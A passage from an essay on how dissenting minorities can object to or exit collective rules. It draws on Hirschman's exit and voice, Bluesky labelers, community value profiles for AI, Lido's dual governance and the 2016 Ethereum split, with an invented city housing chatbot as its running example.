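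The families can't be allowed to impose their formulation, because then the majority's decision wouldn't bind. But the council could do more than record it in the document. It could require the committee, at each review, to answer the families' reasons in writing, consider any new evidence about the cost of larger flats, and explain why it was keeping the primary text. Several participants in Fulay's experiment wanted something similar. One objected that "the majority of people supported this" wasn't a reason, because it didn't address whether the policy was any good. The council could also publish how often a minority formulation had led it to change a rule, grant an exemption or alter what the chatbot does. If that had never happened after several reviews, the families would have good grounds to stop treating the record as a form of influence and look for another way to press their case.

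## Letting dissenters live under different rules

The families with grandparents could also stop trying to change the city's rule and live under a different one. They might move to another city, or the council might let them allocate some flats by their own rule. Either way, they would no longer have to follow the majority's view of who belongs to a household, though the disagreement would remain.

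### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Hirschman (1970) compared two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can press for improvement, which he called voice. Some people who could easily leave stay and argue out of loyalty.

A threat to leave can strengthen an objection. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* gives the example of Sweden's Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market. Even governments led by Social Democrats kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad, so it hardly needed to complain. Some political scientists conclude that objections have power only when the people making them could leave.

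But an organisation can lose its critics this way. If the parents who complain most move their children to private schools, public school officials may simply welcome the drop in complaints. Hirschman added that these parents don't fully escape the public schools, because they still live among people educated there.

Schoppa argues that leaders respond best when leaving is either easy or impossible, since people with no way out have more reason to organise. Leaders respond less well when only some critics can leave, because those who stay lose their help. The invented city could easily be in that position, because residents with savings can rent privately and may also write the best letters. But people who can't leave won't necessarily speak up. Brian Barry, an early critic of Hirschman, pointed out that leaving and speaking are separate choices, so people can do both or neither. Australians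 on benefits couldn't choose another welfare system, and Robodebt still ran for about four years.

Leaving and protesting can be powerful together. In *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993), Hirschman described how mass emigration and growing street protests together brought down East Germany's government in 1989. Until then, people had mostly experienced leaving and protesting as alternatives.

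### Choosing your own moderation

The easiest kind of exit lets people change the rules they live under without leaving the service. On the social network Bluesky, users can choose some of their own moderation. Graber (2023) set out this idea in *Composable Moderation*, before the network opened to everyone.

Independent moderation services, called labelers, attach labels to posts or accounts, such as marking a post as misleading. Users subscribe to the labelers they like, and their apps use the labels to hide, blur or show content. White's *Thoughts tagged "content moderation"* lists services that label AI-generated images, spoilers, pictures that might trigger a phobia, and posts about beans. Others offer a whole extra layer of moderation.

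Users can add to Bluesky's own moderation more easily than they can escape it. The company has built its moderation service into its app, and according to Bluesky's *Labels and moderation*, it can also remove a post from the data that apps across the network receive. A user who wants stricter rules can subscribe to another labeler, but subscribing won't bring back a post that the user thinks Bluesky was wrong to remove.

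Subscribing to a labeler takes little effort, but running one takes technical skill and people to review posts, so a small community may have nobody to do it. The arrangement also has drawbacks for people who keep the default settings. If the users who most dislike abuse hide it from themselves, fewer of them will press Bluesky to remove it. And if a woman hides false rumours about herself, her neighbours can still read them.

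According to Bluesky, subscriptions to labeling services aren't public, so a writer can't see who subscribes to a service that labels her posts. She may want to appeal a label, but the service is accountable to its subscribers rather than to her.

Moderation rules can fairly easily differ from person to person, because two people can see different versions of the same conversation. But a post that reveals where somebody lives needs one rule for everyone, because that person is in danger if anyone sees it.

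### Local values for a shared model

Communities could also set different rules for the same AI model. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) argue in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that societies can hold together without shared goals because they have ways to resolve conflict while people go on disagreeing. An attempt to give AI one set of values may therefore end with one group imposing its own. Appropriate behavior also depends on the setting, since a fantasy game needs some violence that would be wrong in a kindergarten.

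Leibo and several co-authors went further in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), arguing that many overlapping authorities should govern AI. Political scientists call this polycentric governance, and some of the best evidence for it comes from policing. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found in the 1970s that small and medium-sized US police departments often served neighbourhoods better than large ones, although some tasks, such as running a crime laboratory, suited larger bodies. For the housing chatbot, national law might protect residents' data, the council might decide how the chatbot explains the points, and each housing association might decide how the chatbot advises its own applicants. A resident would then have several places to complain, but each authority might blame another.

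*Infrastructuring Contestability* (Mayer, 2025) proposes a way for communities to set their own values. Each community writes a value profile, a set of priorities, rights and duties in a form that software can read. Users can belong to several communities and choose which profiles apply in each situation. The application follows the chosen profiles, within limits that apply to everyone. For example, a profile might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up, and software that designs web pages for its users would have to follow that rule.

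An association of families who live with grandparents could write a profile that treats three generations as one household. The chatbot would then help its members argue for a larger flat without first telling them that grandparents don't count as part of the household. But the council would still score them under its own rule, so they would not get an extra bedroom.

Members who disagree with their community's profile can fork it, which means copying it and changing what they dislike. Copying takes little effort, but the new group needs people with the time and skill to maintain its version. Mayer acknowledges that large, well-funded communities would have an advantage and that people might retreat into closed groups. The original community also loses the members most likely to challenge its profile.

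Mayer's proposal is conceptual and untested. It leaves the hardest cases to rules for resolving conflicts between profiles, so whoever writes those rules will have much of the power the proposal is supposed to spread. Mayer's own policing example shows another limit. A police department would publish a single profile, perhaps giving violent crime a weight of 10 and minor offences a weight of 1. Residents could criticise the weights but couldn't each choose their own, because everyone on a street gets the same patrol.

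### Delay and departure at Lido

In some organisations, software carries out the members' votes automatically, so opponents need time to leave before a decision takes effect. Lido, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, gives them this time in its rules. Ethereum is a shared ledger that thousands of computers maintain and that can also run programs. People help secure it by staking, which means locking up its currency, ether, in return for rewards.

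Lido stakes ether on people's behalf and gives them a token, stETH, that represents it. Holders of another token, LDO, vote on changes to Lido's software, so they could approve a change that puts stETH holders' money at risk. stETH holders can't always leave quickly, because Ethereum handles withdrawals in a queue that can take weeks or months.

Lido's *Dual Governance* describes the protection that stETH holders have had since July 2025:

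1. LDO holders approve a change, which then waits about four days.
2. Opponents lock their stETH in an escrow, a program that holds it for them. If they lock less than 1% of all stETH, the change goes ahead on time.
3. At 1%, the software delays the change for at least 5 days and at most 45. LDO holders can cancel it during the delay, and opponents can take their tokens back.
4. If opponents still have less than 10% in the escrow when the delay runs out, the change can go ahead after a warning period of up to three days.
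5. If they reach 10% and keep it there until the delay ends, a "rage quit" begins. The software turns all the locked stETH back into ether, and no change covered by the scheme can take effect until those withdrawals are complete.

Between the two thresholds, the delay grows in proportion to the opposition. If opponents have locked $s$ per cent of all stETH, the delay in days is

$$5 + 40 \times \frac{s - 1}{9},$$

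so 5.5% buys 25 days. Even a rage quit doesn't defeat the change. A proportional veto would block it, whereas Lido lets opponents get out before it happens.

This protection depends on wealth, since one rich holder could trigger a delay that thousands of small holders couldn't. People who keep their stETH on a centralised exchange can't take part unless they move it first. Those who leave through a rage quit must wait a further 60 to 180 days for their ether, according to Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance*.

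Anyone can avoid that extra wait by withdrawing in the ordinary way, but people who only withdraw don't count towards the thresholds. Lido partly solves this by letting a holder who has asked to withdraw lock her withdrawal receipt in the escrow, which keeps her place in the queue and adds to the opposition. She can therefore leave and object at the same time, as Barry said people could. If a rage quit follows, though, the extra wait applies to her too.

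A rage quit also affects people who stay. It delays useful changes along with the disputed one, and anyone who asks to withdraw after it starts must queue behind the people leaving. In the forum discussion of Lido's *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, one participant asked whether opponents could abuse the scheme to stall a good decision. A contributor replied that this would be expensive, because they would have to lock 1% of all the staked ether. But locked stETH keeps earning rewards, so a rich opponent would give up less than the contributor implied. The contributor also said that Lido's treasury spending and most committee decisions fall outside the scheme, so stETH holders can't use it to delay them.

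The right to leave also depends on the software working. In July 2025 an anonymous researcher reported a fault that could have let anyone prolong a rage quit, freezing governance and preventing people who were leaving from withdrawing their ether. Lido's *[Security Disclosure] DG weakness reported through Immunefi (funds not at risk)* reports that nobody exploited the fault, and Lido has since fixed it.

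A committee of seven can intervene in an emergency, and five of its members can switch the whole scheme off. Lido lists three of the seven under its own teams. The committee's powers were due to expire in June 2026, but Lido put a one-year extension to a vote. The committee is a sensible precaution against faulty code, but it makes the minority's protection depend partly on the committee's restraint.

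### The Ethereum split

In 2016 Ethereum's users had no such procedure when they disagreed about a theft. An investment fund called The DAO, which ran as a program on Ethereum, had collected ether worth about $150 million. In June someone used a fault in the program to take roughly 3.6 million ether, worth around $50 million. The program kept the thief from spending it for several weeks, while users argued about what to do.

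Many wanted to change the ledger to return investors' money. Opponents replied that people could trust a ledger only if nobody could rewrite its results, however bad they were. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87% favoured the change, but the votes represented only about a twentieth of all ether. On 20 July most users moved to the changed version, which kept the name Ethereum. A minority kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

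Unlike Lido's opponents, who take their money and leave the rules to others, Ethereum's opponents kept the old rules. Everyone who had held ether before the split, apart from those the refund affected, held it on both ledgers afterward. But only people with enough computing power and expertise could keep the old ledger running. The old ledger, which was smaller, was also easier to attack. In 2019 and 2020, attackers gained control of most of its computing power and reversed recent transactions to spend the same coins twice. The split also affected people who hadn't taken sides. At first, others could sometimes copy a payment from one ledger to the other, so the sender could lose coins on both.

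### Decisions that people can't divide

Ethereum's users could split because a ledger is easy to copy. But a token that entitles its owner to a dollar in a bank can't be worth a dollar on both copies, because the bank holds only one dollar for it. The city has the same problem because it can't copy its flats.

Suppose families with grandparents make up 2% of the 10,000 households on the waiting list. The council could give their association 2% of the year's 1,500 flats, which is 30, and let it choose the tenants. But if these families are in greater need than other applicants, 30 flats is too few. To give them a share based on need, the council would have to decide how much space they need, which the two sides couldn't agree on. The association could run its own scheme, but the city would still need a common rule for dividing the flats.

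A benefit system has a further difficulty because it takes money from some people to support others. If everyone who expected to pay in more than they received could leave, those who remained would have to pay more or receive less, and more of them would then want to leave.

A court has to give one answer to both sides. Two companies can agree in advance to use a private arbitrator, but a tenant and a landlord can't each choose the law that suits them after a dispute begins. Drivers can choose where to go, but they all have to keep to the same side of the road. In cases like these, a minority needs a good way to object to the common rule, because it can't live under a different one. A legal right to human review doesn't change this, since the reviewer normally applies the same rule.

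### Where toleration ends

A community that sets its own rules can use them against outsiders. If the city let each district allocate its own flats, one district might exclude a religious minority and point out that most of its residents approved. The excluded families would have no vote there, and the neighbouring districts would have to house them. A local rule therefore needs limits that the district can't change.

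Mayer's framework has such limits, which he calls meta-rules. They include human rights, existing laws and widely accepted ethical norms, and he wants communities to agree on them through a broad democratic process. A ban on excluding people because of their religion clearly belongs among them. His list also includes a commitment to ecological sustainability, which people interpret very differently. If a majority puts too many of its own values into the meta-rules, dissenters will have little left to decide for themselves.

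Deciding when to protect people from their own community is harder. The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued that a group may largely govern itself as long as its members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin objected that women and girls often can't leave in practice, because they may lack money or education, or stand to lose their whole family. Leibo and colleagues point out that a group's sense of what is appropriate can keep bad behaviour going.

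Children are in the weakest position. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, when most are about 14, although state law required them to stay until 16. The Court accepted that two more years of school could threaten the Amish way of life. Justice William Douglas partly dissented because the Court hadn't considered what the children wanted. A child who leaves school at 14 may find it harder to leave the community later.

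The families' own scheme could also create a dissenter. Suppose their association treats every grandmother as part of her children's household, and one grandmother would rather live alone. If the city lets the association decide for all its members, she is bound by the association's majority instead of the city's. The city could let her apply for her own flat under the ordinary rule without her family's consent. It should also tell her about this right privately, since she may find it hard to ask in front of the people she would be leaving.
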